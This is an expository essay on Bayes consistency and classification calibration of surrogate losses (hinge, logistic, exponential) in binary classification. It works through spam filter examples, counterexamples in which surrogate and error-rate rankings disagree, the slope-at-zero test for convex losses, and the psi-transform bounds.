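# Bayes consistency as a test of whether a surrogate loss shares the intended objective

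## Surrogate losses, target losses and the claim that they share an objective

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and people usually judge it by its error rate, which is how often it picks the wrong one. Training algorithms typically minimize a *surrogate loss* instead, which is easier to handle, in the hope that the error rate will fall too. Bayes consistency is the best-known mathematical condition under which this works in the limit. If a surrogate is Bayes consistent, then as its average approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate must approach its own lowest possible value too. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out the condition for two-class problems in the early 2000s, and researchers still use it to accept or reject new training losses.

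The condition itself only relates two averages. People often take it to mean that a classifier trained on the surrogate is "really" learning to avoid errors. Whether the mathematics supports that reading depends on what it means for two losses to "share an objective", and the phrase has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### A spam filter and the basic quantities

Take a spam filter. Each message is an input $x$ with a label $y$, which is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else. The filter outputs a real number $f(x)$, the *score*, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The score times the true label is the *margin*, $m = y f(x)$. It is positive when the filter is right and negative when the filter is wrong, and it grows in size as the score moves away from zero. (A score of exactly zero needs some convention, and nothing important hangs on which.)

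The *target loss* is the loss we want to be small on average. Here it is the *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss over the data distribution, which covers all the messages that might arrive, not only those in the training set. For the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

Now suppose half of all messages mention an invoice, 70% of those are spam, and 10% of the others are. Suppose the filter's only input is whether a message mentions an invoice. The best possible filter flags every invoice message and lets the rest through. It is wrong on 30% of the invoice messages and 10% of the others, so 20% overall. No filter can do better with this input, because messages with the same input can have different labels. This 20% is the *Bayes risk*, the lowest risk that any predictor can have on the distribution. A filter that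 flags nothing is wrong 40% of the time, so its *excess risk*, the amount by which its risk exceeds the Bayes risk, is 20 percentage points.

Training is also limited to a set of available predictors, called the *hypothesis class* $H$. If $H$ contained only filters that give every message the same score, the best one would flag nothing, and no amount of data would bring the error below 40%. The Bayes risk does not depend on $H$, because it is the minimum over all measurable functions of the input.

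### Why training minimizes something else

The 0–1 loss is a step function of the margin, equal to 1 for negative margins and 0 for positive ones. Increasing the margin from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore doesn't change the loss. Most training methods look for small changes to the model's parameters that would lower the loss, but almost everywhere on a step function, no such change exists.

Search methods that don't follow the slope also have problems. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, notes that minimizing the number of training errors is typically NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, adds that where the search is not combinatorially hard, using the 0–1 loss directly tends to overfit,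 so the classifier fits the quirks of its sample.

So practitioners substitute a smoother or at least a sloping function of the margin. Three choices dominate the classical theory:

- the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - m)$, which belongs to the support vector machine, a method that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side;
- the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, from logistic regression;
- the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, from AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

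All three are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never dips below the curve. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* why this helps. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average surrogate loss is convex in the parameters too, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard optimization methods apply. They also remark that convex methods had by then largely displaced neural networks. That trend has since reversed, and in a deep network the training loss is no longer convex in the parameters. Deep networks are still trained with these kinds of losses, however. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, extends the logistic loss to many classes and still provides a gradient for training.

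Besides being convenient, surrogates can have a statistical advantage. Bartlett and colleagues point out that minimizing the sample average of a well-behaved surrogate has a regularizing effect. For some very rich hypothesis classes, one can prove uniform bounds on the risk of the surrogate's minimizer, but no such bounds are possible for the minimizer of the training error. On these classes, the surrogate would keep its advantage even with unlimited computation.

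The hinge and exponential losses lie on or above the 0–1 loss at every margin, and the logistic loss does so after division by $\ln 2$, so a small average surrogate loss guarantees a small error rate. This does not establish that the surrogate shares the target's objective. Lin (2004), in *A note on margin-based loss functions in classification*, objected that the upper bound cannot explain the statistical properties of these methods, and the spam filter illustrates why. At any given input, the lowest expected hinge loss is twice the probability of the less likely label. This is 0.6 for invoice messages and 0.2 for the others, so the lowest hinge risk that any filter can reach is 0.4. The bound therefore guarantees only an error rate of at most 40%, which the filter that flags nothing already achieves. The filter with the lowest hinge risk actually attains the Bayes risk of 20%, but showing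 this requires an argument about excess risks, which measure how far each risk is above its own minimum.

### The inference, and four things it could mean

Zhang described boosting and support vector machines as methods that yield good classifiers although they "do not attempt to minimize the true classification error". He then showed that minimizing a suitable convex surrogate also minimizes the classification error "indirectly". It is a short walk from there to the following inference, with $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the target:

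1. Training minimizes $S$.
2. Whatever minimizes $S$ also minimizes $T$.
3. So $T$ is the real objective of training.

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) study disagreement discrepancy, which measures how much more two models disagree on new data than on the original data. Researchers want to maximize it to detect harmful changes in the data or to bound a model's error after such a change, but it is built on the 0–1 loss, so they optimize a surrogate instead. Marchant and colleagues ask whether doing so will "faithfully optimize the true disagreement discrepancy", and they use Bayes consistency as the test. Two surrogates already in use fail it. The replacement they designed to pass reached a larger value of the true discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried, so the test detects something that matters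 in practice. Their question still depends heavily on what "faithfully" and "true" mean.

Claim 1 of the inference is an idealization, since actual training sees a finite sample, searches a limited class and stops at some point. The conclusion needs an argument of its own for the word "real". The trouble with claim 2 is that it is ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- $S$ and $T$ have the same ideal minimizer. Any predictor that attains the lowest possible surrogate risk also attains the Bayes risk for the target.
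- Near-minimizers of $S$ are near-minimizers of $T$. A predictor whose surrogate risk is close enough to the floor must have a target risk close to its floor.
- $S$ and $T$ pick the same best member of a restricted class. Among the predictors in $H$, the one with the lowest surrogate risk also has the lowest target risk.
- $S$ and $T$ rank all candidates the same way. Whenever one predictor does at least as well as another on $S$, it does at least as well on $T$.

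Agreement on the ideal minimizer is the easiest version to state and the least useful alone, partly because the minimizer may not exist. When labels are perfectly predictable, the logistic loss keeps falling toward zero as the scores grow but never reaches it, so a claim about exact minimizers applies to no predictor. The version about near-minimizers avoids this problem and also applies to the imperfect models people actually have. Agreement within a restricted class is a separate matter, because the ideal minimizer may lie outside $H$.

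Agreement on the whole ranking is by far the most demanding requirement. If it held, the member of any restricted class that did best on $S$ would also do best on $T$. I suspect many people tacitly assume it when they see a training loss fall and conclude that the model is getting better.

### Two models that the losses rank in opposite orders

The ranking version of the claim fails in a small example. Suppose the distribution consists of ten equally likely inputs, each with a fixed label. Model A classifies nine correctly with margin 0.1 and one incorrectly with margin −0.1. Model B classifies eight correctly with margin 3 and two incorrectly with margin −1. A's logistic loss is about 0.644 on each correct answer and 0.744 on its one mistake, for an average of 0.654. B's is 0.049 on each correct answer and 1.313 on each mistake, for an average of 0.302. B therefore has less than half of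 A's average logistic loss but twice its error rate.

The table adds a Model C, which is right on all ten inputs with the tiny margin of 0.001.

| Model | Error rate | Logistic | Hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.654 | 0.920 | 0.925 |
| B | 20% | 0.302 | 0.400 | 0.583 |
| C | 0% | 0.693 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

By error rate the order is C, A, B. All three surrogates give exactly the reverse.

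Multiplying the small scores of A and C by a suitable constant lowers their logistic loss without changing any predicted label. This is enough to fix the ranking for C, whose loss goes to zero as the scores grow, but not for A. The best rescaling moves A's margins to about ±2.2 and lowers its logistic loss to 0.325, which is still worse than B's. If A and B are the only members of $H$, minimizing the logistic loss selects the worse classifier, so the surrogate and target losses can also disagree about which classifier is best within a restricted class.

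This does not contradict the claim about near-minimizers. A single wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which adds at least 0.069 to an average over ten inputs, so any model with an average below 0.069 makes no mistakes. A and B both have averages far above 0.069, so this bound does not restrict how the logistic loss orders them.

Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, use "monotonicity" for the everyday assumption that reducing surrogate risk should improve the metric, and they present Bayes consistency as its theoretical support. This seems to overstate the support, since the logistic loss is Bayes consistent for the error rate, yet monotonicity fails on the ten inputs above. Their own examples also suggest this. A ranking model can put a larger share of item pairs in the right order by improving the bottom of the list, while the results at the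 top, which users look at, get worse. Pu and colleagues note that a surrogate can be consistent with several metrics at once and that those metrics can still respond very differently on the way to the optimum.

### Bayes consistency and where it came from

Bayes consistency is the near-minimizer version of the claim, stated with limits. Write $R_S(f)$ and $R_T(f)$ for the surrogate and target risks of a predictor $f$, and $R_S^*$ and $R_T^*$ for the two Bayes risks. The surrogate is *Bayes consistent* for the target if, for every data distribution and every sequence of predictors $f_1, f_2, \ldots$,

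$$R_S(f_i) \to R_S^* \quad \text{implies} \quad R_T(f_i) \to R_T^*.$$

The sequence can consist of any measurable functions, whether or not a training run produced them. The implication holds in only one direction, since Model C has already reached the lowest possible error rate while its logistic loss is still far above its minimum.

Before about 2000, according to Zhang, most people regarded the convex surrogate as a computational heuristic, and the leading explanation of its success was that it pushed the scores of the two classes apart. Zhang credits Leo Breiman with first asking about consistency for boosting-type methods. Breiman showed that, given infinite data, a procedure based on the exponential loss converges to the best possible classifier. Yi Lin studied the support vector machine and, according to *New multicategory boosting algorithms based on multicategory Fisher-consistent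 losses* (2009), proved in 2002 that the predictor with the lowest expected hinge loss is exactly the Bayes rule, which always picks the more probable label. His more general argument, first circulated as a technical report, *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (2001), covered almost every margin-based loss then in the literature. Lin called the property Fisher consistency, which corresponds to agreement on the ideal minimizer. He also gave an inequality linking it to the behaviour of methods that learn from data.

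Zhang gave bounds, for a range of convex losses, that limit the excess error rate in terms of the excess surrogate risk. Steinwart proved that a whole learning procedure can succeed: support vector machines with suitable settings approach the Bayes risk on every distribution as the sample grows. One part of his proof shows that the function space is rich enough, and another shows that the sample is a good enough guide to the distribution. A third part, which he describes as completely independent of the algorithm, shows that low surrogate risk leads to low error. Bayes consistency is only this third part, so a surrogate can have it while a particular training procedure still fails because the function space is too small or there is too little data.

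Bartlett and colleagues then found the exact condition for margin-based losses, publishing it first in a 2003 conference paper, *Large margin classifiers*, and in full three years later. A nonnegative loss of the margin is Bayes consistent for the error rate if and only if it is *classification-calibrated*. This property is defined at each input separately, using the *conditional risk*, which is the expected loss given that input's label probabilities. The loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one label is more probable than the other, restricting the score to predict the less probable label raises the lowest attainable conditional risk. For convex losses, it is enough to check the slope at margin zero.

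Later work extended the theory to multiclass classification, ranking and other targets, but also challenged its starting point. Zhong's dissertation on guarantees for restricted hypothesis classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), calls Bayes consistency "not relevant" when the hypothesis class is smaller than the set of all measurable functions, as it always is in practice. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) likewise treats bounds tied to a hypothesis class as strictly stronger than Bayes consistency. Marchant and colleagues accept that stronger guarantees exist but find them hard to apply to the complex models used in practice, and defend Bayes consistency as a first step. Researchers still use it to design losses. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), for instance, constructs a hinge-type loss for a system of several classifiers and proves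 that the excess target risk is at most a constant multiple of the excess surrogate risk, which implies consistency.

In weather forecasting, and in much of machine learning, "calibrated" has a different meaning. There, a forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Classification calibration does not guarantee this. For the invoice messages, 70% of which are spam, the ideal score under the hinge loss (the one with the lowest expected loss) is +1, and it would still be +1 if 99% were spam. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but its ideal score shows only which label is more probable, not how much more. With the logistic loss, the ideal score is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in the first case and about 4.6 in the second, so the probability can be calculated from it. A trained model's score,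 however, may be some way from the ideal.

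## Checking that the surrogate's best score gives the right label

The condition that Bartlett and colleagues found reduces a claim about every data distribution to a calculation at a single input. Suppose a message that mentions an invoice is spam with probability 0.7, and we can give it any score, regardless of the scores other messages get. We choose the score that minimizes the expected surrogate loss on this message. If the surrogate is suitable for classification, that score should be positive, which labels the message as spam. To check the condition, we work out whether the best score gives the more likely label for this probability and every other except one half.

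### The conditional risk and the definition

Write $\eta$ for the probability that the label at the input is +1, $\alpha$ for the score, and $\phi$ for the surrogate loss as a function of the margin. If the label turns out to be +1, the margin is $\alpha$ and the loss is $\phi(\alpha)$. If it turns out to be −1, the margin is $-\alpha$ and the loss is $\phi(-\alpha)$. The conditional risk is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

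$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

The conditional risk curve depends on the input only through the probability of each label, so two messages with the same probability of being spam have the same curve, no matter how different their text is.

Next, compare two numbers. $H(\eta)$ is the lowest value of $C_\eta(\alpha)$ over all scores. (This $H$ always has an argument, and it has nothing to do with the hypothesis class $H$.) $H^-(\eta)$ is the lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, meaning $\alpha \le 0$ when $\eta > 1/2$ and $\alpha \ge 0$ when $\eta < 1/2$. A score of exactly zero counts as wrong in both cases. The loss is classification-calibrated if

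$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad \text{for every } \eta \neq 1/2.$$

At $\eta = 1/2$ both labels are equally good, so the definition requires nothing there. Swapping the two labels changes $\eta$ to $1-\eta$ and $\alpha$ to $-\alpha$ but leaves the conditional risk unchanged, so we only need to check $\eta > 1/2$.

For most losses in common use, we could simply find the best score and check its sign. But some losses have no best score, because the conditional risk keeps falling as the score grows. For others, wrong-signed scores can bring the conditional risk as close as we like to its minimum without reaching it. Comparing $H^-$ with $H$ covers these cases too.

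### Three losses at an input that is 70% positive

For the hinge loss at $\eta = 0.7$ and scores between −1 and 1, the conditional risk is $0.7(1-\alpha) + 0.3(1+\alpha) = 1 - 0.4\alpha$. It falls to 0.6 at $\alpha = 1$. Beyond 1 the first term is zero and the second keeps growing, so the best score is +1. Among scores of zero or less, the best is zero, with a conditional risk of 1. So $H^- = 1$ exceeds $H = 0.6$, and the hinge loss passes at this value of $\eta$.

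The logistic and exponential losses are smooth, so we can find the best score by setting the derivative of the conditional risk to zero. For the logistic loss this gives $e^{\alpha} = 0.7/0.3$, so the best score is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.847$. For the exponential loss it gives $e^{2\alpha} = 0.7/0.3$, so the best score is half as large. The general formulas in the last column are in Zhang.

| Loss | Best score at η = 0.7 | H(0.7) | H⁻(0.7) | Best score at any η |
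|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | sign of 2η − 1 |
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0.611 | 0.693 | ln(η/(1−η)) |
| Exponential | 0.424 | 0.917 | 1.000 | ½ ln(η/(1−η)) |

All three best scores are positive, and in each row $H^-$ is larger than $H$. Calibration only requires this difference to be greater than zero. Its size varies across the rows and affects how much surrogate error one can tolerate, which the ψ-transform measures.

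The best exponential score reveals $\eta$ just as the logistic one does: the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2\alpha})$, against $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ for the logistic loss. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give a formula that covers every differentiable margin loss for which such a conversion exists. At the best score the two parts of the conditional risk balance, so $\eta\,\phi'(\alpha) = (1-\eta)\,\phi'(-\alpha)$, and solving for the probability gives

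$$\eta = \frac{\phi'(-\alpha)}{\phi'(-\alpha) + \phi'(\alpha)}.$$

The hinge loss has the same slope, −1, at every margin below 1. The formula therefore gives one half for every score strictly between −1 and 1, so we learn nothing from the result.

Whether the score reveals $\eta$ matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the filter should delete a message only if it is at least 90% likely to be spam. With an ideal logistic score, we can move the cutoff from 0 to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and the filter keeps the invoice messages. No cutoff works with an ideal hinge score, because messages at 70% and 99% both score +1. Reid and Williamson define calibration at an arbitrary threshold $c$, with classification calibration as the case $c = 1/2$. They show that a loss on probability estimates is calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1 exactly when it is *strictly proper*,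 meaning that reporting the true probability is the only way to get the lowest expected loss.

### Why the slope at zero settles the matter for convex losses

A convex loss can be tested without checking every value of $\eta$. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss passes exactly when it has a derivative at margin zero and that derivative, $\phi'(0)$, is negative. This is still the usual test. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), for example, states it as the criterion for when a convex loss is consistent.

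One direction takes only a few lines. If $\phi$ has a derivative at zero, the slope of the conditional risk there is

$$C_\eta'(0) = \eta\,\phi'(0) - (1-\eta)\,\phi'(0) = (2\eta - 1)\,\phi'(0).$$

When $\eta > 1/2$ and $\phi'(0) < 0$, this is negative, so some small positive score has a lower conditional risk than a score of zero. A convex curve never goes below its tangent, and the tangent at zero slopes down to the right, so the curve lies above $C_\eta(0)$ everywhere to the left of zero. No negative score therefore has a lower conditional risk than a score of zero, so $H^-(\eta) = C_\eta(0) = \phi(0)$, while $H(\eta)$ is strictly lower. This matches the $H^-$ column of the table, which lists the three losses' values at margin zero: 1, $\ln 2$ and 1.

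Conversely, if the derivative exists but is zero or positive, the same tangent shows that no positive score can do better than a score of zero when $\eta > 1/2$, so the loss fails. A positive slope is easy to repair, though. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, notes that the increasing loss $\max(0, 1+m)^2$ also leads to the right labels if we reverse the rule and predict +1 for negative scores. The sign in the theorem only reflects our convention that a positive score means a positive label, but the requirement that the derivative exist is more serious.

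The theorem's condition applies only at margin zero, so a convex loss can behave oddly elsewhere and still pass. The squared loss, $(1-m)^2$, is 4 both for a confidently correct answer with margin 3 and for a wrong answer with margin −1. Under $|1-m|^5$, the loss behind a boosting algorithm called ARC-X4, both answers have a loss of 32. Both losses are still classification-calibrated, because their slopes at zero are −2 and −5. At $\eta = 0.7$, the best score under the squared loss is $2\eta - 1 = 0.4$, which is positive, and $\eta$ can be recovered from it. Lin was also struck by this, and noted that a loss can penalize answers for being too correct, barely penalize mistakes, and still be Fisher consistent. This is possible because calibration depends only on which score minimizes the expected loss at each input.

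### A kink at zero

The hinge loss has a kink at margin 1, where its slope changes from −1 to 0, but its best score still gives the right label. Moving the hinge one unit to the left gives $\max(0, -m)$, with the kink at zero. A score of zero then has no loss under either label, so it is a best score for every $\eta$ and does not indicate which label is more probable.

One might blame this on the flat part of the curve, so Bartlett and colleagues give an example with no flat part:

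$$\phi(\alpha) = \begin{cases} e^{-2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \le 0,\\ e^{-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha > 0.\end{cases}$$

This loss is strictly convex, decreases everywhere and lies on or above the 0–1 loss, so it meets most informal standards for a good surrogate. But its slope is −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right.

When an input has $\eta = 0.4$, the right label is −1. If we raise the score slightly above zero, the loss under a positive label falls at rate 1 and the loss under a negative label rises at rate 2, so the conditional risk rises at rate $-0.4 + 2 \times 0.6 = 0.8$. If we lower the score slightly below zero, the loss under a positive label rises at rate 2 and the loss under a negative label falls at rate 1, so the conditional risk rises at rate $2 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$. By convexity, the unique best score is zero, with a conditional risk of 1. Zero counts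 as a wrong-signed score, so $H^-(0.4) = H(0.4) = 1$, and the loss is not classification-calibrated.

The best score is zero at both $\eta = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.6$, but the correct labels are −1 and +1, so no convention for labeling a score of zero can be right for both inputs. Bartlett and colleagues assign it the label −1 by convention, which is correct at $\eta = 0.4$. Even there, the convention doesn't help if minimization is imperfect. Scores of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all give the wrong label, although their conditional risks, about 1.095, 1.008 and 1.001, approach the minimum.

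The same calculation for general $\eta$ shows that zero is the best score whenever $\eta$ lies between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the difference in label probabilities outweighs the difference in slopes and the best score has the right sign, so the kinked loss would do no harm on data where $\eta$ always falls outside it. The loss still fails the definition, which covers every $\eta$ other than one half. This matters in practice because a practitioner rarely knows in advance how noisy the labels are.

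Tewari and Bartlett explain geometrically why a kink at zero, and only there, causes this. They plot the points $(\phi(\alpha), \phi(-\alpha))$ for all scores $\alpha$. For a given $\eta$, the pairs of losses with the same conditional risk form a straight line, whose slope depends on $\eta$. Minimizing the conditional risk means sliding this line towards the origin until it only just touches the curve, and the point of contact gives the best score. A score of zero corresponds to the point on the diagonal, where the two losses are equal. If the curve is smooth there, only the line for $\eta = 1/2$ touches it at that point, and the other lines touch it on one side of the diagonal or the other. If the curve has a corner there, lines for a range of $\eta$ on both sides of $1/2$ touch it at that same point, so we can't work out from the point of contact which label is more probable. A corner away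 from the diagonal is also touched by lines for a range of $\eta$, but the same label is more probable for all of them. With the hinge loss, for example, every $\eta$ between $1/2$ and 1 has the same best score of +1.

The kinked loss also shows that lying on or above the 0–1 loss, as the upper bounds in the previous section do, is not enough for calibration. Conversely, Bartlett and colleagues show that any nonnegative classification-calibrated loss can be multiplied by a positive constant so that it lies on or above the 0–1 loss. This follows from the case $\eta = 1$, where the conditional risk is $\phi(\alpha)$. Calibration requires the lowest loss over margins of zero or less to exceed $H(1)$, which is at least zero, so the loss on mistakes has a positive lower bound that we can scale up to 1.

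### Calibration without convexity

*EnsLoss* (2024) describes convexity and classification calibration as "widely accepted requirements" for a loss, but neither implies the other. The kinked loss is convex but not calibrated, while the *sigmoid loss*, $\phi(\alpha) = 1 - \tanh(k\alpha)$ for a fixed $k > 0$, is calibrated but not convex. The sigmoid loss falls smoothly from near 2 for large negative margins to 1 at zero and near 0 for large positive margins.

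Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the conditional risk simplifies to

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = 1 - (2\eta - 1)\tanh(k\alpha).$$

At $\eta = 0.7$ this is $1 - 0.4\tanh(k\alpha)$. As the score grows, the value falls towards 0.6 but never reaches it, because $\tanh$ never reaches 1. So there is no best score, unless we follow Lin and allow a score of infinity. The definition still works, because $H(0.7)$ is the limit, 0.6, and the lowest value among wrong-signed scores is 1, at a score of zero. The same holds for every other $\eta$ above one half, where $H(\eta) = 2(1-\eta)$ is less than 1 and $H^-(\eta) = 1$. The hinge loss has the same values.

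For nonconvex losses, a negative slope at zero is not sufficient, because the loss could dip lower again at some large negative margin, and the best score could then have the wrong sign. Lin's theorem rules this out by also assuming that the loss at any positive margin is lower than at the negative margin of the same size. A derivative at zero isn't necessary, since the 0–1 loss jumps there and still leads to the right label. Lin also mentions a loss proposed for a method called the generalization machine. This loss is 2 for negative margins, drops to 1 at zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin 1 and stays there. At $\eta = 0.7$, a score of 1 has a conditional risk of 0.6, while every negative score has a conditional risk of at least 1.4. For nonconvex losses like these, the test is again to compare $H^-$ with $H$.

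Dropping convexity makes training harder. The sigmoid loss is nearly flat at large negative margins, so a confidently wrong answer produces almost no gradient. The check at a single input doesn't detect this problem, because it tests only where the loss is low, not how an algorithm might get there.

### From single inputs to the whole distribution

The analysis so far covers a single input, but Bayes consistency is a claim about averages over a distribution. Four steps connect the two.

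First, the surrogate risk of any predictor $f$ is the average of its conditional risks. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability of the positive label at input $x$, then

$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\eta(X)}(f(X))\big].$$

Second, the lowest possible surrogate risk is the average of the lowest conditional risks, $R_S^* = \mathbb{E}[H(\eta(X))]$. No predictor can do better because none can go below $H(\eta(x))$ at any input, but predictors can come arbitrarily close. For any positive tolerance, a score whose conditional risk is within the tolerance of the lowest at one value of $\eta$ is also within it at nearby values, so a finite list of scores covers every $\eta$ from 0 to 1. A predictor that looks up $\eta(x)$ and outputs the corresponding score from the list therefore has a risk within the tolerance of $\mathbb{E}[H(\eta(X))]$. Building this predictor requires knowing the true label probabilities,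 but it is a measurable function, and $R_S^*$ is taken over all measurable functions.

Third, subtracting the two averages gives the excess surrogate risk as an average of terms that are never negative:

$$R_S(f) - R_S^* = \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\eta(X)}(f(X)) - H(\eta(X))\big].$$

Wherever $f$ gives the less probable label, its excess surrogate risk at $x$ is at least $H^-(\eta(x)) - H(\eta(x))$, which calibration makes positive. The excess risk is never negative at any input, so a good result at one input can't cancel a bad one at another.

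In the spam filter example, $H^-(\eta) - H(\eta)$ for the hinge loss is $|2\eta - 1|$, which is 0.4 for the invoice messages and 0.8 for the others, of which 10% are spam. Each group makes up half of all messages, so a filter that gives the invoice messages the worse label has an excess hinge risk of at least 0.2, and one that gives the others the worse label has at least 0.4. The lowest hinge risk is 0.4, so any filter with a hinge risk below 0.6 gives both groups their best label and attains the Bayes risk of 20%. The plain upper bound guaranteed only an error rate of at most 40%.

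Fourth, we have to deal with distributions that have many inputs, including some where $\eta$ is very close to one half and a wrong label adds very little to the surrogate risk. Giving the less probable label at $x$ raises the error rate there by $|2\eta(x) - 1|$, since at $\eta = 0.7$, for instance, we are wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. Pick a small number $\delta$ and call an input nearly balanced if $|2\eta(x) - 1| < \delta$. Nearly balanced inputs can add at most $\delta$ to the excess error, whatever we do with them. On the rest, $H^- - H$ is always positive, and because both functions are continuous in $\eta$, it can't get arbitrarily close to zero. So it is at least some positive constant $c_\delta$, and the share of inputs in this group with the less probable label is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by $c_\delta$. Adding the two parts gives

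$$R_T(f) - R_T^* \;\le\; \delta + \frac{R_S(f) - R_S^*}{c_\delta}.$$

As the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the second term vanishes for any fixed $\delta$, and we can make $\delta$ as small as we like. The excess error therefore goes to zero, which is Bayes consistency.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the reverse implication with a distribution that puts all its weight on one input. If a loss is not calibrated, there is some $\eta \neq 1/2$ at which wrong-signed scores have conditional risks approaching $H(\eta)$, and they give the input that $\eta$. For the kinked loss, let $\eta = 0.4$ and let the predictors output 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The surrogate risk tends to its minimum of 1, but the error rate stays at 60% when it could be 40%. Calibration at each input and Bayes consistency over all measurable functions are therefore equivalent for binary margin losses. *Unified Binary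 and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (2023) calls Bayes consistency the "consistency transfer property", because good performance transfers from the surrogate to the 0–1 loss. Tewari and Bartlett prove a corresponding equivalence for more than two classes, where calibration is harder to check.

The second step, which replaced the minimum of an average by an average of minima, requires that we can choose the score at each input independently. A filter whose only feature is whether a message mentions an invoice has two possible inputs, and a linear score with an intercept and one weight can take any pair of values on them, so the step is valid. If we add a second feature, whether the message contains the word "urgent", there are four possible inputs but only three parameters, an intercept and two weights. The scores for a message with neither word, with "invoice" alone and with "urgent"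 alone then determine the score for a message with both.

As Zhang observes, it is enough for the class to contain the predictor with the best score at every input; full independence is not required. For the logistic loss, this predictor is $\ln(\eta(x)/(1-\eta(x)))$, and a linear model contains it if these log-odds are linear in the features. For the hinge loss, it is a function that takes only the values +1 and −1. If the class contains nothing close to the best scores, its lowest surrogate risk is above $\mathbb{E}[H(\eta(X))]$. Training then has to accept worse scores at some inputs to get better ones at others, and the compromise that minimizes the surrogate risk can differ from the one that minimizes the error rate.

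## Measuring how much surrogate error the target can tolerate

Training stops before it reaches the lowest possible surrogate risk, so a real model always has some excess surrogate risk. Bayes consistency only covers the limit in which this excess goes to zero. In the worst case, a model with an excess logistic risk of 0.01 has an error rate 14.1 percentage points above the Bayes risk. The inequality that completed the proof of Bayes consistency gives a much looser bound of about 51 points, even with the best choice of $\delta$.

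### The calibration function and the ψ-transform

The *calibration function* of a surrogate gives the smallest excess surrogate risk a model can have at each level of excess target risk. If a model's excess surrogate risk is below the function's value at 0.05, its excess target risk can't be 0.05.

Start with a single input. The wrong label there raises the error rate by $|2\eta - 1|$. An excess error of $\theta$ therefore arises when the more probable label has probability $(1+\theta)/2$ and the score has the wrong sign. The least excess surrogate risk in this situation is

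$$\tilde\psi(\theta) = H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

For the invoice messages, 70% of which are spam, $\theta$ is 0.4. The value of $\tilde\psi$ is 0.4 for the hinge loss and 0.082 for the logistic loss.

With many inputs, the same average excess error can arise in several ways, some with a lower surrogate risk than others. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with an unusual loss that is 2 at margin 1, 3 at margin −1, 0 at all other positive margins, and 4 everywhere else. Suppose the excess error is one third. If it comes from a single input with $\eta = 2/3$, the excess surrogate risk is at least 4/3. Now suppose that a third of the inputs have a certain label, the rest have evenly balanced labels, and the predictor gets every certain one wrong with margin −1. The excess error is again one third, but the excess surrogate risk is only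 $\frac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$.

To allow for such mixtures, we replace $\tilde\psi$ by the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. This is the *ψ-transform*, written $\psi$. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, $\tilde\psi$ is already convex and $H^-$ always equals $\phi(0)$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

Bartlett and colleagues prove that for every nonnegative margin loss, every distribution and every predictor $f$,

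$$\psi\big(R_T(f) - R_T^*\big) \;\le\; R_S(f) - R_S^*.$$

If the loss is classification-calibrated, $\psi$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so we can invert it to get an upper limit on the excess error. If the loss is not calibrated, $\psi$ is zero for some positive $\theta$, and the inequality allows that much excess error even when the surrogate risk is at its minimum.

### Why the inequality holds and why no better one exists

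The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Let $W$ be 1 at inputs where $f$ gives the less probable label and 0 elsewhere. The excess error is then the average of $W\,|2\eta(X) - 1|$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi\big(\mathbb{E}[W\,|2\eta(X)-1|]\big) &\le \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\psi(|2\eta(X)-1|)\big] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\big(H^-(\eta(X)) - H(\eta(X))\big)\big] \\
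&\le \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\eta(X)}(f(X)) - H(\eta(X))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses Jensen's inequality and the fact that $\psi(0) = 0$, which lets us move $W$ outside $\psi$. The second line holds because $\psi$ is never larger than $\tilde\psi$. The third compares conditional risks at each input, as in the proof of Bayes consistency, and its right-hand side is the excess surrogate risk.

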